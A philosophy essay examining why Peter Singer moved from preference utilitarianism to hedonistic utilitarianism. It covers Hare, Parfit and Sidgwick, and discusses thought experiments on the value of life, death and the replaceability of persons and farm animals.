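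If the hedonist's answer to Street's dilemma fails, the dilemma also threatens critics who believe in an objective list, because it applies to the value of knowledge and friendship as much as to the badness of pain. If nothing is good independently of what people value, then what is good depends on what they do value, which includes friendship and truth as well as pleasure. That conclusion would suit preference theorists better than anyone else in the dispute.

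If the answer succeeds, how things feel gives us evidence about the value of pleasure and pain that it can't give us about other goods. A real friendship and a perfect imitation feel the same, so we can't tell from the feeling that the real one is better. Someone with a toothache, though, has evidence that it is bad without having to judge an imagined case. We can therefore reasonably be much surer that a toothache would be bad for Polly than that her ignorance is. This is a reason to give her ignorance less weight, but hedonism gives it no weight at all.

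## Why Peter Singer moved from preferences to pleasure

Singer was writing about Sidgwick as early as 1974, but he did not accept Sidgwick's hedonism until more than thirty years later. He changed his view because he came to believe that some reasons for acting do not depend on what anyone wants, and to doubt that getting what one wants is what makes a life go well.

### How Hare's theory led to preferences

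Singer said on Sean Carroll's podcast, Mindscape, that as an undergraduate in the 1960s he thought moral judgements only express feelings. According to Philosophize This!'s *Episode 208*, he was also a hedonistic utilitarian at the time, so his later move to pleasure was partly a return. He then studied at Oxford with Hare, who treated moral judgements as prescriptions, which are more like commands than statements of fact. Hare added that anyone who uses moral words, as in "you ought to do this", must prescribe the same thing for every similar case, including those in which she would suffer from it.

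Hare's route from this rule to preference utilitarianism goes roughly as follows:

1. To say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for all similar cases, whichever position one occupies in them.
2. To prescribe this sincerely, one has to imagine being each person affected, with that person's preferences at their full strength.
3. What one can then prescribe is whatever best satisfies all these preferences together, with stronger ones counting for more.

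Suppose a student has a preference of strength 3 for practising the trumpet at midnight, and her neighbour has a preference of strength 5 for sleeping. If the student imagines being both of them, her neighbour's preference is stronger, so she can't say that she ought to play. She can reach this conclusion without asking whether music or sleep is good.

Singer built *Practical Ethics* (1979, second edition 1993) on preference utilitarianism. In *Interview with Pr. Peter Singer* (Delord, 2006), he said that because he was "a preference utilitarian", his goal was for beings with conscious preferences to have what they prefer, as far as possible. He saw no further goal behind that one. But on Oxford University Press's blog, Crisp explains that Singer used preferences to judge the lives of persons and was readier to accept hedonism for most other animals, such as mice.

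The weak point in Hare's argument is that it relies on the meanings of words. Someone can stop using "ought" and "good" and do as he likes. In *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), Singer says he tried for years to show that such a person is irrational, and eventually decided he couldn't within Hare's theory. The second step is also open to doubt, since a person can vividly imagine craving a cigarette without wanting anyone to smoke.

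### What Parfit changed

Singer's doubts first appear in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (Singer, 2011). In the preface, he says he is "more ready to entertain" the idea of objective ethical truths but does "not yet embrace" it, and he credits a draft of Parfit's *On What Matters*. In the first chapter, *About Ethics*, he still allows that people who deny that ethical facts exist may be right. In a comment for the National Humanities Center (2011), he called the question too big to answer there and told readers to read Parfit.

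Parfit was arguing against the view, which goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, that every reason for acting starts from something the person wants. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain as much as anyone does, unless it will come on a Tuesday. Offered a pinprick on Monday or an hour of agony on Tuesday, the man chooses the agony, though he knows it will hurt as much as on any other day. If his reasons depend only on what he wants now, he has no reason to prefer the pinprick, which is hard to believe.

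A follower of Hume might answer that on Tuesday the man will badly want the agony to stop, and that this future desire gives him a reason now to avoid it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that future desires can give present reasons only through some principle of prudence, which the man's present desires do not supply. Schultz quotes this reply in *The Point of View of the Universe*, a review that shares its title with their book.

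The English philosopher Bernard Williams did not find such cases convincing. He held that a person's reasons come from her own projects, so a surfer has a reason to practise on small waves, but someone who dislikes the sea does not. Singer told Walker, in *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, that Parfit could not understand how Williams failed to see any other kind of reason. Parfit also worried that such deep disagreement among thoughtful people would cast doubt on whether there are any moral truths.

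If Parfit was right, Singer had lost his old reason for treating preferences as basic. Outside Hare's framework, Singer told Wiblin and colleagues, "you are much more open" to thinking that things can be good whether or not people prefer them. But those things could include knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. Parfit's argument also allowed Singer to give up preference utilitarianism without requiring him to, since someone could still hold that satisfying preferences is objectively good.

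Singer's dates for this change do not quite fit together. In 2019 he thought he had abandoned Hare's theory about 15 years earlier, yet in 2006 he was calling himself a preference utilitarian, and in the 2011 edition he was still undecided about objective truth. He may have lost faith in Hare's argument well before he had a replacement for it. The preface also mentions a separate source of doubt, which is whether creating a new being can make up for killing another. In his 2025 foreword, Singer admits that the third edition awkwardly combines preference utilitarianism with the idea that happiness is good impersonally. He says his doubts arose at about the same time as the publisher's deadline.

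### Hard cases for the preference theory

Parfit imagines wanting a stranger to recover from an illness and never hearing of him again. If the stranger recovers, Parfit's desire is satisfied, but Parfit is no better off. The usual remedy is to count only desires about one's own life, but it isn't always clear which desires those are. Suppose a woman gives up a baby for adoption and hopes for forty years that he is happy. He is, but she never hears of him. Her hope is about his life, but also about how the hardest decision of her own life turned out. A hedonist doesn't need to decide whether the hope is about her own life, because her son's happiness does her no good unless it affects how she feels.

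A preference utilitarian could stop claiming that satisfying a preference always benefits someone, and still count every preference. But that would favour popular people. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug, and each has a preference of strength 100 to live. One is a film star with 10,000 distant fans, each of whom has a preference of strength 0.1 that she live. The total is 1,100 for the star and 100 for the other patient, even if the fans will never learn who got the dose.

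Singer addressed a version of this problem in his 2006 interview with Delord. He said that white people in the American South of the 1950s were deeply disturbed at the prospect of sitting next to African Americans on a bus, but that it was right to give most weight to the people most directly affected. That seems correct, but the rule doesn't follow from weighing preferences by their strength. Hedonism avoids only part of the problem. Under hedonism, the wishes of fans who never find out don't count, but the white passengers' distress does, because they felt it.

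Ill-informed desires are easier for a preference theorist to deal with. On Mindscape, Singer gives the example of a man who, in a rage, wants to hit someone who insulted him. Hare's solution was to count what people would want if they were calm and fully informed. This works well here without requiring an independent standard of what is good. The man also wants to keep his job and his friends, and if he considered the facts calmly, he would see that he could lose both by throwing the punch.

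Odd desires that survive full information are a problem for the theory. Suppose a woman knows everything relevant and calmly wants to spend her life counting bathroom tiles, although it bores her. Sidgwick, as Singer explains him, pointed out that once we ask what people would want if they were rational, we have to ask whether there are reasons to want happiness and no reasons to want certain other things. If "rational" means only calm and well informed, the theory implies that the tile counter's life is going well. If it means wanting what is worth wanting, we need to know what is worth wanting before we can say which desires count, and the theory no longer explains what makes things good.

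A defender of informed preferences can accept that the tile counter is doing well. If she has understood every alternative and still wants to count tiles, a theory that implies she would be better off at parties may seem as alien to her as Railton feared. Parfit's example is a problem for Hume's view of reasons, but it doesn't refute preference theories of well-being either. When Tuesday comes, the man will want the agony to stop as much as anyone would, so a theory that counts desires at the time people have them can imply that he chose badly.

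Addiction causes more difficulty for the preference view. Parfit imagined being offered a drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. Once addicted, you would wake every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, and there would always be one beside the bed. If every satisfied desire makes a life better, forty years on the drug would bring 14,600 benefits, yet hardly anyone would accept the offer. The addicts mentioned earlier were in a similar position, since their wanting stayed extreme long after the pleasure had gone.

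A preference theorist can reply that only a person's preferences about her life as a whole count, and that most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This gives the right answer about the drug but makes it hard to explain why a hot lunch is good for someone who wants one, since few people's preferences about lunch concern their whole lives. A hedonist can say more simply that the injections are worthless because nobody enjoys them. But if the drug gave a little harmless pleasure each morning, the hedonist would have to recommend it.

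The book's objections are very damaging to the simple view that every satisfied preference makes a life better. But a theory that counts only informed preferences about one's own life can answer most of them, though it involves some vagueness and leads to a few odd conclusions. Schultz therefore goes too far in finding the objections so damaging that they seem to rule out a satisfactory desire theory.

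### From preferences to pleasure

Even if every preference theory failed, hedonism would not follow. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that if no desire theory is satisfactory, the most plausible alternative is Sidgwick's view that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves for a sentient being. But an objective list theorist can agree with everything they say about addicts and strangers. According to Schultz, the book rejects objective lists partly because hedonism "can be seen as an objective list theory with just one item". This is a poor reason to limit the list to pleasure, because if pleasure can be good for people whether or not they want it, perhaps friendship can too.

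Singer gave Wiblin and colleagues a different reason. He argued that a universe without conscious beings would contain nothing of value, so value must lie in states of consciousness. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A universe without conscious beings would contain no friendships either, yet a friendship involves more than what goes on in two people's minds.

In *Twenty Questions*, Singer gives his co-author, de Lazari-Radek, most of the credit for his change of view. He still considered himself a preference utilitarian when they began the book, though he already had doubts, and "the final push" came from her criticism of that view and her response to Nozick's experience machine. It makes sense that Nozick mattered so much, because preference utilitarians could easily explain why most people should stay out of the machine: they want real lives. This had been an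 advantage over hedonism. Singer and de Lazari-Radek argue that readers are confusing the moral value of a real life with its value to the person living it. If so, the advantage largely disappears, though not in the case of the two astronomers.

How far Singer moved depends on what he means by pleasure. He and de Lazari-Radek follow one of Sidgwick's definitions, that pleasure is a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly recognise as desirable when they have it. They explain that this does not limit pleasure to intelligent beings, just as a mushroom can be poisonous even if nobody eats it. So a hen can feel pleasure without recognising anything as desirable. On Mindscape, Singer more loosely described good states of consciousness as the kinds "that you like to have for their own sake". This is close to Heathwood's theory that pleasure is a kind of satisfied desire. If Singer accepted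 that theory, he would still be counting preferences, but only those about how one's own experience feels.

### Sidgwick's axiom

Singer's reason for counting everyone equally had also come from Hare's theory, and he replaced it with one from Sidgwick. Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are clear, consistent with one another, able to withstand careful reflection and accepted by competent thinkers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer find three such principles in his work. The axiom of justice is that what is right for one person is right for anyone in similar circumstances. The axiom of prudence is that nobody should prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later. The axiom of benevolence is that other people's good is as important as one's own.

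The argument from benevolence to hedonic utilitarianism has five steps:

1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than the equal good of another.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general and not merely at some part of it.
3. So each person ought to give others' good the same weight as her own.
4. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
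5. So each person ought to aim at the greatest total of pleasure minus pain.

Sidgwick meant the phrase "the point of view of the universe" figuratively. In a 2014 talk at the Carnegie Council, Singer explained it as meaning that people can detach themselves from their own desires and think as if from a universal standpoint. From that standpoint, it makes no difference whether someone lives in New York or Mali, or is not yet born.

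The fourth step is a separate claim, which a preference utilitarian can reject while accepting the first three. In 2016 Singer and de Lazari-Radek corrected a sentence in their book that implied otherwise. They wrote that if only the free choices of moral agents had value, the axiom would require no concern for animals that cannot make such choices. Singer regards the axiom as equivalent to the equal consideration of interests, a principle he had defended for decades and now supports with a different argument.

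Sidgwick did not think the argument succeeded, because he could not show that it is irrational for someone to put her own good first. He called this conflict between duty and self-interest the dualism of practical reason. In the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics*, he concluded that the attempt to give duty a rational basis had failed. According to Schultz, this is one reason he spent so much of his life on psychical research. Evidence of a just afterlife would have shown that duty and self-interest agree in the end.

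### Using evolution against egoism

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to settle the conflict with a debunking argument, first in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) and then in the book. Singer often introduces the method with a case from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. An adult brother and sister have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and nobody is harmed. Most students who read the case said the siblings were wrong to have sex but couldn't say why. One explanation is that humans inherited an aversion to incest because incest used to produce unhealthy children. If so, the students' reaction is poor evidence that these siblings did something wrong.

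They apply the same test to egoism and benevolence:

1. Creatures that look after themselves tend to leave more descendants, so people would find egoism reasonable whether or not it was true.
2. Creatures that make sacrifices for strangers tend to leave fewer, so natural selection does not directly explain belief in universal benevolence.
3. The best explanation of that belief is that people grasp its truth by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it was useful for other things.

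People can do advanced mathematics for the same reason, though it never helped anyone survive on the savannah. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that this argument depends on our reasoning abilities having evolved together. If moral reasoning had evolved separately, natural selection might have eliminated any insight that made people sacrifice themselves for strangers. They concede that there is reason to doubt the abilities evolved together, because mathematical and deductive reasoning seem to use different parts of the brain.

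Crisp objected that evolution does not favour egoism either, but concern for oneself and one's relatives. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, but not for one brother, since brothers share on average half their genes and first cousins an eighth. A strict egoist who didn't care about his cousins would not die to save eight of them. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after oneself usually helps to spread one's genes, with exceptions when relatives' interests conflict with one's own, while sacrificing one's own interests to help strangers hardly ever does. This is a difference of degree, and they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

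Walker suggested to Singer that belief in impartiality might have evolved too, through culture, because it helps people cooperate across the world. Singer answered that selection needs variants that die out, and there has been only one humanity. His answer addresses competition between whole civilisations, but a moral idea can also spread because people copy their more successful neighbours. Singer agreed it is probably no coincidence that impartial ethics became more popular as the world became more connected, but he attributed this to people understanding one another better.

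Parfit raised a different problem, which is that a person may have some extra reason to care about herself even if egoism is false. Suppose that after a shipwreck you can save either yourself, with 30 years left to live, or a stranger with 32. Parfit thought you would have a strong reason to save yourself and only a weak moral reason to make the outcome two years better. Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that this leaves out the stranger's point of view. Her reason to want you to save her concerns 32 years, which is more than your 30. This is a good reply if her reason should count as much for you as your own, but Parfit was questioning whether it should. To answer him, they have to rely on the debunking argument again.

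Crisp has since moved some way towards them. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which borrows the title of their earlier paper, Crisp (2025) imagines two planets. On one, rational beings throw away good things for no reason, and on the other, they give their own interests no special weight. He finds the first group's rationality more doubtful. He also suspects there may be no lasting self for an egoist to care about. But he thinks we should suspend judgement about ethical theories when equally capable philosophers disagree about them.

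None of this helps decide between preferences and pleasure, since preference utilitarians reject egoism too. The debunking argument may even count against hedonism if, as *Evolution and impartiality* argues, it also undermines the belief that suffering is bad. In the book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer say that an intuition is most reliable when careful reflection makes it seem self-evident, other careful thinkers independently agree, and nobody can plausibly explain it away. Hedonism fails the second condition, since few philosophers endorse it.

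### Whether the view has held

Reviewers have tended to prefer the book's utilitarianism to its hedonism. Schultz, who thanks both authors for comments on his draft, thinks it may be the most significant defence of act utilitarianism since the nineteenth century, but he describes its defence of Sidgwick's hedonism as "subtle, tentative and guarded". Suikkanen (2014), in *Review of Katarzyna De Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer's The point of view*, praises the replies to standard objections to utilitarianism. He finds the metaethics weak because De Lazari-Radek and Singer say very little about their own positive view and misunderstand its main rival. He ranks the defence of hedonism between the two.

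Some critics think Singer chose the wrong alternative to preferences. In *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*, Perry's collection of essays on Singer's work, utilitarians and Christian writers ask whether ethics should aim at satisfied preferences or at objective goods such as friendship, intellectual curiosity and meaningful labour. Many objective list theorists would agree with Singer that wanting something doesn't make it good, but would ask him why pleasure should be the only good.

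Singer has held this view for more than a decade and has become more definite about it. In 2016 he was "currently inclined" to accept pleasure as the ultimate good. In 2019 he called hedonistic utilitarianism the most defensible view but said he was not 100 per cent convinced. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would side with aliens who wanted to take over the earth and would be happier here than humans are. Singer said he would, if that produced more happiness overall. On Mindscape, recorded after he retired from Princeton, he said, "I'm now a classic hedonist", which surprised the host, Sean Carroll, who had thought he was still a preference utilitarian. In late 2025 Singer wrote that some essays about his earlier work would be more relevant to his current views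 if they took account of his move to hedonism.

Singer still uses preferences as evidence of how things feel. He sometimes asks audiences to imagine a fairy who offers them an hour of the greatest pleasure they have ever felt, followed by an hour of the greatest pain. Most people refuse, and Singer concludes that the worst pains are further from neutral than the best pleasures. He may be right, but the refusals are weak evidence, because people may fear pain more than they will mind having it, or remember their worst hours better than their best.

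## The value of one life: length, death and replacement

If the value of a life is its total pleasure minus its total pain, enough extra years of mild pleasure can make up for any lack of intensity, and the order in which pleasures come makes no difference. This view also makes it harder to explain why it is wrong to kill someone painlessly and create another, equally happy person in her place.

### Haydn and the oyster

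In a 1997 book on Mill, Crisp imagines a soul in heaven waiting for a life on earth (the passage is online as BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*). An angel offers it a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, travel, and be successful, cheerful and popular. The oyster will feel only mild pleasure, like that of someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, which will end at 77, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

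Suppose Haydn's life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year, for a total of 77,000, and the oyster's contains 1 unit a year and no pain. After 77,000 years the totals are equal, and from then on the oyster's is larger. After 77 billion years its life is a million times as good as Haydn's. A different ratio would change only how long the oyster takes to reach these totals.

Some hedonists accept that a long enough oyster-like life would be better than a human one. Kraut (2017) explains in *Oysters and Experience Machines* that the British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart reached this conclusion long before Crisp. McTaggart held that it would be true even if the human had a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a recent blog post, calls the case for choosing the oyster overwhelming. But many people say they would choose the human life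 however long the oyster lived.

Kraut sets out several ways to resist McTaggart's conclusion. One is that the oyster's pleasures may not add up, because it has no idea of itself as lasting through time. It has something good now and something good later, but never more good overall. But then pains would not add up either, and a month of pain would be no worse than an hour for a hen that had no idea of tomorrow.

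A hedonist might also reply that each year of faint pleasure adds less than the one before. If every year is worth 0.01 per cent less than the last, the oyster's total never reaches 10,000 units, however long it lives. The same discount reduces Haydn's total by less than half of one per cent. But if the decline is only 0.001 per cent a year, the oyster overtakes Haydn after about 147,000 years. The reply therefore works only at certain rates of decline, and hedonism gives no reason to choose one of them. It also conflicts with Bentham's sum, which has no such discount.

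Kraut prefers to say that some goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of them is better than any amount of a lower good. A student who writes a few A papers is better than one who writes any number of C papers. This resembles Mill's view of higher pleasures, and the difficulty is saying where the lower order begins. Suppose we make Haydn's life 10 per cent less pleasant but 20 per cent longer, which looks like a fair trade. After 66 such trades, the life contains just under 1 unit of pleasure a year and lasts nearly 13 million years. Anyone who prefers Haydn's original life must refuse at least one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better. Kraut could refuse the trade that removes the last of the music, but a hedonist who counts only how pleasant an experience is has no reason to stop there.

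Kraut thinks that only experiences are good for us, but he is not a hedonist, because he thinks pleasure is only one part of what makes an experience good. His reason is that someone who had looked forward to hearing an orchestra would be disappointed to get the pleasure without the sound. The oyster is therefore a problem for hedonism even if the experience machine is not. A reader who thinks Polly is as well off as Molly can still prefer Haydn's life to the oyster's, because it contains much more than mild pleasure.

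Hedonists can also reply that our intuitions about such long periods are unreliable. Nobody can picture 77,000 years, which is about 15 times as long as writing has existed. If 77,000 years and 77 billion seem much the same to us, we are probably not reacting to the total.

A smaller case avoids this problem. An hour at Haydn's level contains as much pleasure as 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at the oyster's. Suppose a dying woman can have either one more hour as good as any she has known or seven weeks of drowsy warmth without boredom. If she would choose the hour, she is not doing so because she misjudges large numbers. But many people would find this choice harder than the one between Haydn and the oyster, which suggests that the huge numbers explain some of the original reaction.

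### The shape of a life

The idea behind Nozick's rising and falling lives is that an upward slope makes a life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this the "shape of a life hypothesis".

*Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) describes two lives that contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. One begins in deprivation and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. Like Nozick, Velleman expects most people to prefer the first.

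Velleman doubts that this is because later years count for more. A politician who could have ten years of success in his thirties or in his fifties, and knew nothing else about the two careers, would probably not mind which he got. He would care if he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier one just before a sudden fall. Velleman concludes that later events change what earlier events mean in the story of a life. For example, an election victory makes the politician's years of hard work worthwhile, but a lottery win that lets him retire makes them unnecessary.

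Velleman gives a similar example about marriage. A woman has ten unhappy years with her husband. In one version they divorce and she is happy with someone else, and in the other the marriage recovers and she comes to see the bad years as the foundation of her happiness. If each bad year scores −2 and each of the next thirty scores +4, both versions total 100 points. A hedonist must say they are equally good for her, but Velleman thinks the second is better because her efforts were not wasted.

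A hedonist can answer that a woman who thinks her bad years led to something worthwhile will usually feel better about them, and that this pleasure improves her life. For total pleasure to stay equal, something else must go slightly worse in this version of her life, and readers may forget to imagine it. If she never notices the connection between her bad years and what followed, or doesn't care about it, it is hard to see how it benefits her.

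Velleman considers the related suspicion that people silently assume the joys and miseries of later life are more extreme. He replies that if we asked people for their reasons, they would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. But the experience machine surveys suggest that the reasons people give for their choices are not always the real ones.

Other explanations also suit a hedonist. Levine, in *happiness over the course of life*, describes the view that we want our happiest times to be still to come, and that this wish affects how we judge other people's lives. We may also enjoy a happy ending to a life as we would in a novel. Cahn and Vitrano (2025), in *The Trajectory of a Life*, argue that people who prefer the improving life play down the advantages of early success and exaggerate those of late success. They compare two philosophers who receive their doctorates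 in the same year, one of whom publishes a major work within a decade. That philosopher may have forty years to enjoy her reputation, and someone who thinks only of how her career ends could easily overlook those years.

Velleman also objects that if the value of a life is the sum of its moments, a childhood permanently raises or lowers how good that life can be. Readers of a biography do not finish the chapters on a happy childhood thinking that its subject already has fifteen good years counted toward a total. A hedonist can accept that a happy childhood is a permanent gain. This seems right for a child who dies at fifteen, since her happiness was just as good for her even though it led to nothing later.

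### What death takes away

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because good and bad depend on sensation and the dead feel nothing. Other hedonists can reply with the deprivation account, on which death is bad for someone because of the good things it prevents. If a woman dies at 40 and would otherwise have lived to 80 at an average of +3, she loses 120 point-years of pleasure. This is a loss even if she feels nothing after death. If those forty years would have contained more pain than pleasure, death would have been good for her.

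On this view, the wish to go on living has no weight of its own. Suppose two patients each have 120 point-years ahead of them, and one longs to live and the other does not care. If both die in their sleep, hedonism implies they lose equally. The first patient's wish matters only if it affects how someone feels, for instance by making her dread the night. Or suppose a novelist wants one more month to finish her last book, but the month will contain more pain than pleasure, even counting the pleasure of finishing. A hedonist must say that it would be better for her to die tonight.

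Preference theories avoid these conclusions but have trouble with animals. *Can Death Harm Non-Persons? (2009)*, a blog post, explains that on these theories, death does not harm a being that wants nothing from the future. They imply that painlessly killing a calf that cares only about the present does it no harm, even if it would have had fifteen happy years.

In *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of a 2015 collection, Sebo writes that Christopher Belshaw thinks death harms only beings with categorical desires. These are desires that give someone a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see her children grow up. Belshaw thinks cows have none. Ben Bradley thinks they have some, and that death could harm them even if they did not. A hedonist can agree that death harms cows without deciding whether they have categorical desires.

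The deprivation account also seems to make a newborn's death worse than a young adult's, since the newborn usually loses more years. The philosopher Jeff McMahan avoids this by holding that the strength of an individual's interest in a future good depends partly on how closely her present mind is connected to the mind she will have when the good arrives. He allows in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan 2025) that even bare continuity of consciousness counts for something. If you knew that you would lose all your memories and desires within an hour and that someone would then torture your body, you would still have reason to be afraid.

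Suppose a newborn and a woman of 20 die when they would otherwise have lived another 80 and 60 years at +3. They lose 240 and 180 point-years. If we multiply the newborn's loss by 0.05, because her connection with her future is weak, and the woman's by 0.9, because hers is stronger, the results are 12 and 162. Bentham's sum has no such multiplier. A hedonic utilitarian can say that the woman's death usually causes more grief, but not that her lost pleasure matters more than the newborn's.

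### Replacing one animal with another

In 1896 the English essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be hardly any pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this reasoning the replaceability argument. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen who would have had three more years at +2 well-being per year, and hatches a chick who would not otherwise have existed and will have three years at the same level. The hen's death takes 6 points from total well-being and the chick's life adds 6, so the total stays the same, or rises if someone enjoys eating the hen.

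The argument is compatible with the hen losing something, because it relies on the total view, on which pleasure in a new life counts as much as pleasure in an existing one. On the prior-existence view, which counts only beings who will exist whatever we do, the chick's pleasure cannot make up for the hen's loss.

Singer points out that if this reasoning works for animals, it also works for humans with similar minds. He imagines parents who have each child cloned as a source of organs. Genetic changes keep the clone's mind at the level of an infant's, and it lives happily until doctors painlessly kill it. Defenders of this practice could say, as Stephen said of pigs, that without the demand for organs there would be no clones. Singer thinks it is hard to accept the argument for pigs but reject it for clones without favouring humans merely because they are human.

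Singer uses an example from Parfit to support the idea that creating a happy being can count as much as helping an existing one. A pregnant woman could take a pill to cure a defect in her fetus. Another woman could avoid having a child with the same defect by waiting three months to conceive, though she would then have a different child. Neither woman takes the precaution, and Singer thinks their actions are equally wrong.

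McMahan objects that the number of people is the same whatever each woman does, whereas replacement involves creating someone extra. He compares saving a 20-year-old who will live to 80 with creating a person who will live to 60. Both choices give someone 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe the reasons for them are equally strong.

### How preferences were supposed to protect persons

Singer used to think that replacement was acceptable only for beings that are not aware of themselves as existing over time. *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995) examines how Singer's defence of this view changed. He first suggested applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior-existence view to those with it. In the second edition of *Practical Ethics*, he dropped this combination and argued that preference utilitarianism separates the two groups well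 enough by itself, since killing a person usually frustrates her wish to go on living.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why new satisfied preferences could not make up for the frustrated one. Singer answered with what he called the debit view, on which creating a desire puts a debit in a moral ledger and satisfying it only cancels the debit. We do not, for example, make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. Suppose someone with a desire to live of strength 100 and 60 points of pleasure ahead of her dies, and an exactly similar person takes her place.

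| What counts | Loss | Gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, as Hart understood them | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Preferences, on the debit view | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Pleasure | −60 | +60 | 0 |

Singer saw that the debit view implied it would have been better if none of us had been born, since everyone dies with some wishes unsatisfied and so every life leaves a debit. He avoided this alarming conclusion by adding that some things, such as pleasure, have value whether or not anyone prefers them.

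McMahan argues that this addition leaves Singer with a dilemma. If the pleasure in a new life can outweigh its unsatisfied desires, then enough pleasure in new lives can also outweigh a person's desire to live when that person is killed to make room for them. If no amount of pleasure can outweigh an unsatisfied desire, it is wrong to have children. The philosopher Leslie Francis had raised a related problem in 2011. In a reply for the National Humanities Center, Singer agreed that credits could outweigh debits. He claimed only that creating a being with an equally good life does not make up for killing an existing one. In 2025 Singer accepted that McMahan had ably shown the difficulties with his combined view, but he left it to younger philosophers to reply in detail.

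### Killing persons on Singer's present view

In *Twenty Questions*, Singer accepts that being a person has no direct significance under hedonism. He thinks self-awareness still matters indirectly, because beings who know that someone is killing others like them will fear for their own lives. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes another reason from de Lazari-Radek and Singer, which is that killing a human being usually causes more unhappiness to those close to the victim. They also consider whether self-aware beings can feel greater pleasure, but add that such beings can presumably feel greater misery too.

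These reasons do not cover a killing that nobody discovers. Suppose a hermit without friends has 40 years ahead of him at +2. A doctor could kill him in his sleep and thereby make it possible for a new person to live 40 years at +3. The total would rise from 80 to 120, and nobody would grieve or be afraid. A hedonic utilitarian can say that the doctor should follow a strict rule against killing because she could easily be wrong about the consequences. Zuolo replies that Singer has not shown that such rules would hold in secret, where utilitarians may act on principles they would not teach openly.

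Almost nobody has to kill one person to create another. People can have a child while the hermit goes on living, so killing him would normally only reduce total happiness. Secret replacement is therefore much less of a practical threat than Zuolo suggests, but the utilitarian's objection to killing the hermit still depends on the circumstances.

Singer may also have lost less by changing his view than it first appears. McMahan argues that whether persons are replaceable depends on whether utilitarians count benefits to people their acts bring into existence, not on whether they measure those benefits in preferences or pleasure. If the debit view fails, Singer's old theory did not protect persons from being replaceable either. McMahan rejects utilitarianism and thinks a better total does not ordinarily override the moral constraints against killing.

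### Farm animals with good lives

Farms routinely replace animals because barns have limited room. In *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, Delon notes that far fewer people object to painless killing than to unnecessary suffering. Singer says the replaceability argument can't justify modern factory farms, where the animals' lives seem to be more of a burden than a benefit to them.

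Suppose a better farm has room for 100 hens, each of whom could live eight years at +2 points of pleasure a year, for a total of 1,600 points. If the farmer instead kills each flock after two years and replaces it, four flocks have 400 points each, which gives the same total. If fear at slaughter takes 1 point from each hen, the four flocks lose 400 points. But a natural death may be worse than a quick one, so letting the hens grow old doesn't clearly produce a higher total.

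In a response to *Animal Liberation Now*, the campaign group United Poultry Concerns asks how morality could justify killing a happy chicken years before it would otherwise die. Hedonists can agree that each hen loses six good years, but they disagree about whether happiness in new hens makes up for that loss.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that it does not. According to Sebo, she thinks utilitarians should judge outcomes by how they affect individuals rather than by an impersonal total. On this view, killing a hen makes her worse off, whereas a chick who is never hatched does not exist to lose anything. Singer says he takes Višak's criticism seriously. But McMahan points out that views that consider only whether individuals are made better or worse off have trouble explaining why it is wrong to create a being whose whole life will be miserable. Shelly Kagan, in the same collection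 as Višak, finds the total view more plausible overall and accepts that animals with no interests in the future are replaceable.

*Against Animal Replaceability* tries to reject replacement without giving up the total view. It argues that a new animal's life cannot make up for killing the old one, because the killing alone does not produce that life and the farmer must also breed the new animal. This is a reason to judge the slaughter separately, but a utilitarian can also judge the farmer's whole plan. If the alternative is keeping no hens, the total view still favours raising happy hens and killing them.

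Even preference utilitarians may not be able to treat most farm animals as replaceable. A commentator on Singer's chapter observes that a cow walking towards greener grass wants something she can get only if she lives a few more minutes. Killing her on the way would frustrate that desire, though the desire is much weaker than a person's wish to see their children grow up.

In *Animal Liberation Now* (2023), Singer says he is still unsure whether it is good to create animals who will have happy lives, and whether doing so can justify killing them. He once thought it was nonsense to say that we benefit a being by creating it. He is now less sure, because most people think we can harm a child by conceiving it when we know its life will be short and painful.

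Even if happy animals are replaceable, this may not justify eating meat. Singer notes that if we should create as much happiness as possible, we might have to replace most human beings with a much larger number of small, happy animals, such as mice. A defender of meat could avoid this conclusion by giving a reason to prefer happy people to happy mice. But the same reason would count against most livestock farming, because growing plants can feed more people than raising animals, except on land suitable only for pasture.

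## Adding up lives: what the formal results show

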